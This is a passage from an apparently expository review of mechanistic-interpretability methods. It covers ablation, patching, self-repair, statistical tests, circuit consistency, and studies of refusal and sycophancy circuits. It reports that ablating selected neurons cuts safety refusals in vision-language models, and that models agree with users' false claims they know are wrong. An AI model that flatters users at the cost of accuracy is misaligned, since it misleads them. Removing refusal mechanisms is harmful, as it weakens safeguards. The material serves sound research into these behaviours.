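Testing on held-out prompts guards against circuits that fit quirks of the dataset, but a random portion of the same dataset may be too similar to the prompts used to find the circuit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, studied refusal in models that read both images and text. In one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating a single neuron cut refusals prompted by harmful images by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the collection used in the search, but had no effect on images from other sources.

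An intervention can also stop a behaviour by breaking the model. A common check is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

When Li and colleagues removed 500 directions from one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals fell by 27 points, but perplexity rose by 1,083%. The model refused less because it could barely process language. Perplexity is measured on a fixed text, so it may not show that a model repeats itself when writing freely. Someone still has to read or grade the altered model's own replies.

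### When later components compensate

Ablation can understate a component's role because later components make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are one example. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023 and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that the compensation replaced about 70% of the original contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6.

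Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. But a search with a fixed cut-off may drop the head, and the backups are invisible as long as the main head works. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that some compensation happens without a backup. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so removing a large contribution can amplify what remains.

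One remedy is to freeze the later components while measuring a head's direct effect, so that they can't compensate. Another is to silence the parts already found and search again. Li and colleagues ran three such rounds in each of ten models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, successive rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons that support refusal of harmful text. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38–78% of the final set.

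Some of the neurons found in later rounds may have narrowly missed the first cut-off rather than being true backups. Three rounds may also be too few, since in Gemma 4 31B the third round yielded 30 neurons, one more than the second. Self-repair is also one possible reason why necessity tests of a sycophancy circuit failed in a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Activations the model never produces

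Zero ablation can create unrealistic values, so Li and colleagues instead replaced each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests. They checked that the patched activation vectors kept at least 99.5% of their original length on average.

Patching from another prompt gives each component a real value, but those values may never occur together in a normal run. Shi and colleagues found a sign of this when they replaced activations with those from a prompt with swapped words. For both the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing only the circuit's connections did more damage than replacing every connection in the model. Replacing every connection reproduces the corrupted run, which is a normal run of the model, whereas replacing only the circuit's connections mixes two runs. Some of the circuit's measured necessity may therefore come from the mixing. The pattern disappeared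 when they used zero ablation instead.

Conclusions about the circuit can also depend on the replacement value. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in small image classifiers by replacing activations with either zeros or averages, then let the replacement values vary over the range that slightly altered images could produce. Depending on the classifier, only 38–58% of the circuits found with zeros and 33–63% of those found with averages stayed close to the full model over the whole range.

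Agreement between several kinds of replacement is stronger evidence than a high score with one, since each kind has different faults.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction in an activation because a concept may occupy only part of it. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned in 2023 that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs.

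For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 in both runs, although later layers would respond if it changed. Copying the whole clean activation into the corrupted run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the output.

Now suppose the experimenter patches only the diagonal direction, to which both numbers contribute equally. The clean and corrupted activations differ along this direction because their first numbers differ. Patching in the clean value adds 1 to both numbers, turning (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the later layers respond and the output changes. The direction tracks the input through the first number and affects the output through the second, but in normal runs the first number has no effect on the second.

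Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the word "illusion" was misleading. They argued that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet the formal definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

Patching the whole component as well is a simple check that is useful however the dispute is resolved. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the direction patch may have activated a dormant pathway. Steering calls for similar caution because adding a vector can push activations to values they never reach on their own. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction to produce it.

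### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two different circuits can pass all the same tests. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, $v_1$ alone outputs $x_2$, and so do $v_2$ and $v_4$ together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. These two circuits share no components, and each stops working if any part is removed. Removing either circuit from the full network makes the output 0 for every input, so both are necessary. Both also pass the completeness test, because removing a component changes the circuit and the network in the same way. Pairing $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$ gives four such circuits, so the network has five including $v_1$.

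In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether this problem affects mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They used the statistical term identifiability, which means that the evidence can single out one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit, here $v_1$, gives one answer, but the choice reflects a preference for short explanations, not evidence about the network. All the components run at once, and no further test of the output would show that any one of the five circuits is the real one.

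Exclusive or is an extreme case because every component can flip the answer. Language models do have redundant paths, though, so researchers should present the circuit in an atlas entry as one circuit for a behaviour, not necessarily the only one.

### Hypothesis tests and guarantees

Shi and colleagues turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three strict statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on half of the prompts, give or take ten percentage points. In the independence test, the scores of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. The third test checks for superfluous edges, as described above.

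Shi and colleagues applied tests of equivalence, independence and minimality to four circuits that researchers had found by hand. The circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one that completes descriptions in Python code passed only minimality. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not reveal a defect, and defects are harder to detect with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would pass a bad circuit.

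The circuit a search returns also depends on the sample of prompts. In separate work on EAP-IG, Méloux and colleagues treated a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate. They found, according to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), that paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits markedly. In the animacy study, circuits from three random samples of the data overlapped by 80–100%, but all the samples used the template "The … was … by the", so the study did not test the effect of rewording.

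Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee against small changes in the data. Their method randomly deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise, it abstains. The guarantee covers any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

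$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The formula holds because an edited example can affect only the runs in which it isn't deleted. A run deletes all $r$ edited examples with probability $p^r$, so the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. If the share starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, which rearranges to the formula.

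With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.9$, the formula gives $r = 4$. Each run would use about 20 of the invented entry's 200 prompt pairs, and the guarantee would cover changes to any four pairs, but not rewording all 200.

In GPT-2 small, the only language model tested, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with equal or better accuracy. But a stable circuit can still be wrong. If every prompt shares an accidental feature, the components that respond to it may be just as stable as those that produce the behaviour.

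Hadad and colleagues prove a different property, that a circuit matches the model over a continuous range of inputs. They feed the same input to the network and the circuit and use a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output, to show that the two never differ by more than a set amount. On four small image classifiers, only 9.5–46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling had this property. The verified circuits all had it and were similar in size to the sampled ones, but each took 3 to 50 minutes on average to find, instead of less than a second.

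Verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models. Verification is also harder for language than for images, because a small change to an image produces another image, but most points between two token vectors do not correspond to any text.

### Models with a planted circuit

Researchers can check a method directly on a model whose circuit they already know. Shi and colleagues used two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a program that converts a written algorithm into transformer weights. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. Both known circuits passed all three strict tests, so a correct circuit can pass them, at least in these simple cases.

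InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of models that are trained instead of compiled. The training rewards a model when patching its components has the effects that a chosen circuit predicts. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark takes its known-circuit model from this collection, and exact patching of edges did worse than guessing on that model.

Failure to find a planted circuit is more informative than success, because a method that succeeds may still fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench models are trained to respond predictably to patching, so they may lack the backup and opposing heads that make real circuits hard to find. A behaviour in an ordinary model may also depend on many components with gradually decreasing effects, without the definite boundary of a planted circuit. Finally, planted circuits implement algorithms that someone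 can write down, so they don't test a method on behaviours such as flattery or deception, which have no agreed algorithm.

### Controls in two studies from 2026

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) shows how well-chosen controls can rule out rival explanations. In the task, Gemma 2 2B completes patterns of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). It got 17% of ABA patterns right with one example in the prompt and 99% with ten. Earlier researchers had identified three groups of heads that together solve the task. When Wessel copied the activations of all three groups from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, accuracy rose to 88%.

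The copied activations might simply have contained the answer token. To test this, Wessel patched only the middle group of heads, which seem to carry the rule, using activations from a donor prompt that followed the same rule as the target but shared no tokens with it. This donor raised accuracy from 16.5% to 54%, while the ordinary donor raised it to 70.5%. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained without shared tokens, which is good evidence that these heads carry the rule itself. The other third may depend on particular tokens.

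Patching in any set of heads from a ten-example prompt might also have raised accuracy. Wessel patched the same number of random heads from outside the circuit, and accuracy in Gemma fell to 9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, random heads raised it from 59.5% to 66.5%, while the circuit's heads raised it to 94.5%. So 7 points of the 35-point gain may not be specific to the circuit. The random heads matched the circuit in number and token position, but the paper does not describe matching them by layer. A stricter control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads.

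Wessel also had to avoid choosing heads that scored well by luck. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so testing each at the usual 5% level would select about ten even if none mattered. She randomly flipped the signs of the scores 5,000 times and each time recorded the highest average score of any head. A head counted as significant only if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of even one false selection to about 5%. The study is a single-author workshop paper on a simple task, but its controls would suit almost any patching experiment.

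Li and colleagues faced a much larger search, with about a million neurons per model. A probe first reduced these to between 1,800 and 2,300 candidates. They then patched candidates one at a time on 250 harmful requests and measured the drop in the probability of a refusal. For comparison, they did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, distributed across the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. Each candidate's score was

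$$Z = \frac{\text{candidate's average effect} - \text{mean effect of controls}}{\text{standard deviation of control effects}}$$

They converted these scores to p-values and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected neurons. The procedure sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05 \times k/n$, and selects the first $k$ neurons. It is more lenient than Wessel's test because it allows a few false selections in order to miss fewer real ones. If it selects 88 neurons, the average number per model in this study, about four of them could be false.

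The weak point is the step from scores to p-values. If 88 of 2,000 candidates pass, the weakest must have a p-value of 0.0022 or less, which is about one in 450. Three hundred control neurons are too few to show how often such an extreme effect occurs by chance, so the calculation assumes that control effects are normally distributed. The controls also calibrate only single-neuron effects, so the effect of ablating all 88 neurons together needs to be compared with the effect of ablating random sets of 88.

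The team then ablated all the selected neurons at once. Refusals fell by 9–33 points on held-out requests and by 2–21 points on a separate set of questions, while perplexity changed by less than 2% in seven of the ten models. The team also compared two measures of refusal, one based on key phrases and the other on a judge that read the full replies. In some models, ablation mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", and the judge still counted most of the replies as refusals. In the most extreme case, the judged refusal rate changed by only 9% as much as the key-phrase rate.

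### A checklist for an atlas entry

An entry with the following information would let a reader judge how far to trust it:

- how many prompts the researchers used for the search, and how many separate ones for testing, including reworded prompts
- faithfulness and necessity, with the replacement values behind each
- the largest completeness gap, and how hard the researchers looked for it
- results for many random sets of components, matched in number, kind and layer
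- how many components the search tested, and how it corrected for chance findings
- whether the researchers searched again after silencing the first components they found
- for a direction, the effect of patching the whole component
- how much the circuit changes with new samples and paraphrases
- perplexity, and a judgement of the altered model's own replies
- the effect of the same intervention on other behaviours

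## Whether each behaviour has a circuit of its own

Anyone compiling an atlas assumes that a model uses much the same parts every time it shows a given behaviour, and that those parts matter less for everything else it does. A circuit can be faithful and necessary without meeting either assumption. If the parts change from prompt to prompt, an entry describes an average that may not match the computation on any single prompt. If other behaviours depend on the same parts, someone who disables them to stop a model flattering its users may also damage its arithmetic.

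*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a preprint from May 2026, calls the two properties consistency and specificity. It measures them across six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic expressions, indirect-object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. It covers five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

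### Measures of consistency and specificity

The researchers scored every component on 1,000 examples of each task, one example at a time, with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching. The top 10% of components on a single example form that example's circuit, $C_i$. A component belongs to the task's circuit, $S$, if it appears in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers:

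$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If example circuits have 70 components and on average 63 of them belong to $S$, reuse is 90%.

The study measures the circuit's necessity by comparing it with a random set of the same size and makeup from outside the circuit. Necessity is the accuracy after ablating the random set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scores 80% intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

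Specificity needs several tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the percentage points of accuracy that task $A$ loses when the experimenter ablates task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 70 points, and removing each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 40, the gap is 30. A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much damage, on average, as removing the task's own.

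| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Heads and MLP blocks recur across examples but are barely specific to a task. Neurons are specific, but few of them recur. These figures come from zero ablation, and replacing activations with averages instead produced the same pattern.

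### Why whole components look the same for every task

Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% of its components contains 24 components. If all 24 were MLP blocks, any two circuits would share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks. The circuits for logic expressions and indirect objects were identical in Gemma.

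Some of the missing specificity may be due to the circuit size chosen. Removing nearly every MLP block probably ruins a small model for any task, which would push the gap towards zero. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

The matched control has a related weakness in Llama 3.2 3B, where every example's addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks. A random set drawn from outside the circuit can therefore contain only attention heads. The high necessity of the EAP-IG circuits may partly reflect this mismatch.

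Relevance patching selects more heads and fewer MLP blocks, at least in Gemma, but its circuits still had an average gap of only 5.4 points. The researchers also split each pair of task circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, except that ablating those exclusive to addition removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the other tasks' accuracy. So a component-level circuit can be specific to its task, at least for a task as unlike the others as addition.

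The overlap between two circuits depends heavily on the search methods used to find them. The study measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random selections of 10% of the components would score about 0.05. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task scored only 0.23. Overlap between atlas entries therefore means little unless the same method produced both, because a change of method can reduce overlap more than a change of behaviour does.

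### What a shared head does

Researchers had earlier taken shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues drew this conclusion after finding that GPT-2 Medium uses overlapping sets of attention heads to identify indirect objects and to name colours. A shared algorithm is plausible here because both tasks require the model to pick one of several items in the prompt and copy it. The same year, Michael Lan and colleagues found a common sub-circuit for continuing series of numerals, number words and months.

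*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* objects that these comparisons cannot distinguish a shared algorithm from components the model needs for every task, because they include no unrelated tasks. The circuits for addition and school science also share most of their components, though few people would say the two tasks share an algorithm. The objection is weaker when only attention heads are counted, since most of the components shared by unrelated tasks are MLP blocks. Of the 17 components common to all six task circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads.

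One of the three heads sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another, head 18 of layer 15, attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in indirect-object sentences. It may be a general-purpose fetching head, but attention weights on 16 prompts per task are weak evidence for that.

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) directly tested whether a shared head has the same function in different tasks. Their prompts list three facts about whether arrows connect the points A, B and C. One instruction is to check whether both steps of the path from A to B to C exist, and the other is to check whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. The facts stay the same, so only the task changes.

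They chose three heads and one later point in the residual stream, shifted a head's output slightly up and then down, and recorded the response further on:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the shift at head $i$, and $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the resulting readings at the later site $j$. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct arrow more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. Its influence on the second head went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

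In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett asked Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B whether one of two numbered facts was marked as present. They left the written prompt unchanged and shifted an early activation by the average difference between its values for "read fact 2" and "read fact 1". Both models then answered about the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and still answered correctly on all 512 where the answers agreed. Random edits of the same kind changed nothing. Before the edit, the third head responded mostly to changes in fact 1. The edit raised fact 2's share of its response by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen.

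The same head can therefore track different information from one task to the next, though all the evidence here comes from short puzzles about arrows. How much this head matters is less clear. Restoring the second or third head to its original output undid only 0.6–1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer, so the heads may be responding to a switch that happens elsewhere. The researchers also predicted how a change in one head would affect a later one. A prediction fitted to the current condition beat one averaged over both conditions by 53.6% in Gemma, but by only 5.0% in Qwen.

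An atlas that lists a head under two behaviours doesn't show whether the head does the same job in both. The same doubt applies to reports that sycophancy and lying share heads, or that separately fine-tuned misaligned models share them. An experimenter could check by patching the head's output from a prompt for one behaviour into a prompt for the other. If the head does the same job in both, the patch should carry the relevant information across.

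### Neurons and learned features

The neuron-level circuits come closer to being specific to one behaviour, as an atlas entry should be. Circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. Larger circuits were less specific. Under EAP-IG, the average gap fell from 29.4 points with the top 10% of neurons to 18.1 points with the top 30%.

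Their weakness is that an example's circuit consists mostly of neurons that appear in few other examples' circuits. The small recurring part still matters, because ablating it reduced accuracy far more than ablating random neurons did. But an entry that lists only recurring neurons leaves out about 96% of the neurons the search selected for a typical example.

The researchers used publicly available sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B to test whether learned features combine the strengths of both units. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, but most of the difference came from one task, addition. Features were about as specific as neurons. The only clear gain was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features per task, compared with 2,242 neurons. Dictionaries four times as large did not raise reuse on the three tasks tested.

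Features that recur across examples of a task can be unnecessary for performing it, as in indirect-object identification. The search found 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples, but ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top features of each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

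The invented atlas entry could contain the same error. Its 200 questions all have the form "I think ... Is that right?", so the features that recur most reliably might respond to that phrasing and have little to do with agreeing. Varying the wording would help, as would checking that the recurring features are necessary for the agreement.

None of the six tasks requires a free-form reply, and no model has more than 4 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that a larger model might have the capacity for circuits that are both stable within a task and distinct between tasks. They did not test features in the other four models, or the cross-layer transcoders used for attribution graphs.

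### One task, several computations

Low reuse could mean that a model handles different examples in different ways. The usual search would never reveal this, because it averages each edge's score over all the examples before choosing edges, and so always returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows what happens when the search wrongly assumes that the examples share a circuit.

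The researchers built a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding (recalling, for example, which object is in which box). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found on each task alone did poorly on the other task. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither.

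The mixed circuit would pass the usual faithfulness test as the mechanism for whatever task someone said the dataset represented. A "deception" dataset that contained role-play, honest mistakes and deliberate lies could also produce a faithful circuit.

Researchers are unlikely to mix arithmetic with boxes by accident, so the study also looked for the same problem within single tasks. It built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of items. For example, one indirect-object variant mentioned three people instead of two, and one entity-binding variant asked about the eighth object instead of the first. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. For each pair, the researchers found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other, counting a failure only if the loss exceeded the noise estimated for the test data.

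In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one of them did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

The seven mutual failures are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more, as adding three numbers probably does compared with adding two. That would be one mechanism with an extension, and a single atlas entry could describe it if the search used the harder variant.

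The proposed remedy is to group the examples before searching. The method records which edges matter for each example, compresses the records, clusters them with a standard algorithm, and runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. It separated examples of different tasks cleanly, and it put the two variants into different groups in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. The resulting circuits were less convincing. They clearly covered different variants in four of those seven pairs, but circuits from random groups did so in two. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also told the method how many variants to look for within a task, which they could not do for a behaviour like flattery, because the number of mechanisms is unknown. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

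### Different circuits, one computation

Circuits can also differ when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, drew three fresh samples for each, and ran ACDC on every sample in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

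In the largest model, circuits for different conditions had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from two samples of the same condition. The search returned a substantially different set of edges nearly every time, and word frequency added little to that variation. The low overlap between conditions is therefore weak evidence that rare and common words have separate mechanisms.

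To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges that ACDC had found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition's prompts. They define transfer efficiency as

$$TE = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition where ACDC found the edges}}$$

A value near 1 means the edges help all conditions alike. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the edges' own condition and by 73.3 on the others. In all but the smallest model, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions restored at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the common core. The paper calls the apparent differences "phantom specialization" and attributes them to redundant routes in the model, with tiny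 differences in the data determining which ones a pruning algorithm keeps.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test can detect a real one, so the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt to select one of them. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of the ten models had learned both rules and used different components for them. In those six, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21 and transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the test detected the difference.

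The frequency circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better. Transfer efficiency on this task was 0.94 to 0.99.

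A common testing shortcut would have hidden much of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. When the researchers did so, the accuracy of the common core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit tested this way may appear to work on almost any related prompt, so an atlas entry should state whether the test kept only the selected connections.

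### Overlap and transfer measure different things

One of these papers finds that a task can contain several mechanisms, and another that different circuits can express one mechanism. These findings are compatible because the papers varied different things. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first may change what the model has to compute, whereas replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule intact. Both papers base their findings on whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another.

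Overlap alone is a poor substitute for that test. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, pairs of variants whose circuits worked in both directions had a median Jaccard index of 0.54, and pairs that worked in only one direction had 0.55. The two measurements are more informative together:

| Edge overlap | Does each circuit work on the other's prompts? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The same mechanism |
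| High | No | A few unshared edges make the difference |
| Low | Yes | Redundant routes for one computation |
| Low | No | Different mechanisms |

A mixed dataset could also mislead in the second row, because two behaviours may share many general-purpose edges but differ in the few that matter.

Studies appear to conflict more seriously over whether different tasks have different circuits. Arithmetic and entity binding clearly do when the experimenter keeps only the edges of one task's circuit and tests it on the other task. Yet *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing one task's components hurt performance on the other tasks almost as much as performance on that task. The results differ partly because one study used edges and the other used whole components, and partly because one kept only the circuit while the other removed it. If two tasks both need an early MLP block, removing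 it breaks both. Keeping only the edges for arithmetic retains that block but discards whatever else entity binding requires.

Two behaviours can therefore have distinct mechanisms and still be impossible to disable separately by ablating heads and MLP blocks. A map that explains a behaviour well may not show how to switch it off. The researchers say that their results apply less directly to interventions on a direction in the residual stream, which leave the rest of a component's output unchanged. No one has yet run the full set of consistency, specificity and transfer tests on refusal, flattery or lying.

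### New checkpoints and larger models

Developers keep training their models and replace them with larger ones, so the value of an atlas of circuits also depends on how long its entries stay accurate. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed two circuits, one that identifies indirect objects and one that gives the next item in a series, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that the algorithm stayed stable while the individual components fluctuated.

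In the copying experiments, lists of edges seemed to become less reproducible as models grew. An average of 73.7% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions in the smallest Pythia model, compared with 27.2% in the largest. Transfer between conditions improved over the same range of model sizes. However, the smallest model was bad at the task, and five models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of ability.

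*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studied another small model, OLMo-2-1B, at ten checkpoints in a training run of about 4 trillion tokens. The researchers searched for new circuits at each checkpoint and counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. By this strict measure, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. It was below 26% for most of the main training stage after that.

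Here, circuits became less consistent as the model learned the tasks, contrary to what one might expect. The model was close to chance on addition, multiple choice and the science questions for most of that stage, so high early reuse on those tasks can't reflect a mechanism for solving them. It may only mean that a model early in training processes all prompts in much the same way. Consistency is therefore weak evidence unless the model can perform the task.

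The results changed quickly in the last stage of training, which used about 51 billion tokens of selected data, little more than 1% of the total. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%. Reuse rose to 30–33% on that task and fell to 7% on indirect objects. A larger circuit for indirect objects, made from the top 30% of components, had a necessity of 50–70% throughout the main stage but 9–13% afterwards. These necessity figures are rough, because OLMo-2-1B has only 272 components and removing even a few at random lowers its accuracy a lot. They still suggest that a short final stage of training can overturn a result that held for trillions of tokens.

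These measurements show how consistent the model's circuits were at each checkpoint, but they do not track particular heads from one checkpoint to the next, which someone updating an atlas would need. The clearest evidence on fine-tuning remains the entity-tracking experiment with Llama-7B, in which the fine-tuned models kept the base model's mechanism and added components to it. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B had specificity gaps as small as those of their base versions, but the study did not compare their components.

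An address such as "head 9 of layer 14" has no meaning in a model with a different number of layers, and the head at that address may do something else after further training. A description of what the head does is more likely to carry over. Researchers can use the description to look for heads with a similar role in a new model, then patch those heads to see whether the old explanation still holds.

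## Sycophancy and lying

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Two detailed maps of it from 2026 appear to contradict each other. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* silenced a small set of attention heads, and most of the models tested leaned further towards agreeing with false claims. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, also silenced a small set of heads, and their models agreed less. Both studies used factual questions and some of the same models, but they built their contrast pairs differently, so they may have found heads with opposite effects.

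### Heads for agreeing and heads for judging

The first study, a single-author preprint from April by Pandey, covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It compares two tasks. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this "factual lying", although it involves no deception. The two tasks use different trivia questions, so an attention head can't rank highly on both merely by responding to the same names.

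To rank the heads, the study measures how much each head's output changes with the truth of the claim:

$$w_h = \lVert W_O^{h}\,(\bar{v}_h^{\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}_h^{\text{right}}) \rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}_h$ is the average output of head $h$ over prompts with a wrong or a right answer, and $W_O^{h}$ is the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream. The score needs no patching, so it is practical even for a model with 5,120 heads.

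The study keeps about the top $\sqrt{N}$ of a model's $N$ heads for each task, so two random lists of that length would share about one head. The shared fraction ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B (13 of 15 heads), with a median of 67%.

General-purpose heads could produce some of this overlap. To check this in Gemma-2-2B, Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with other tasks. The overlap stayed at 13 of 15 when the new task also required judging whether an answer was correct, but fell to 5 of 15 when it did not. So general-purpose heads probably account for only part of the overlap.

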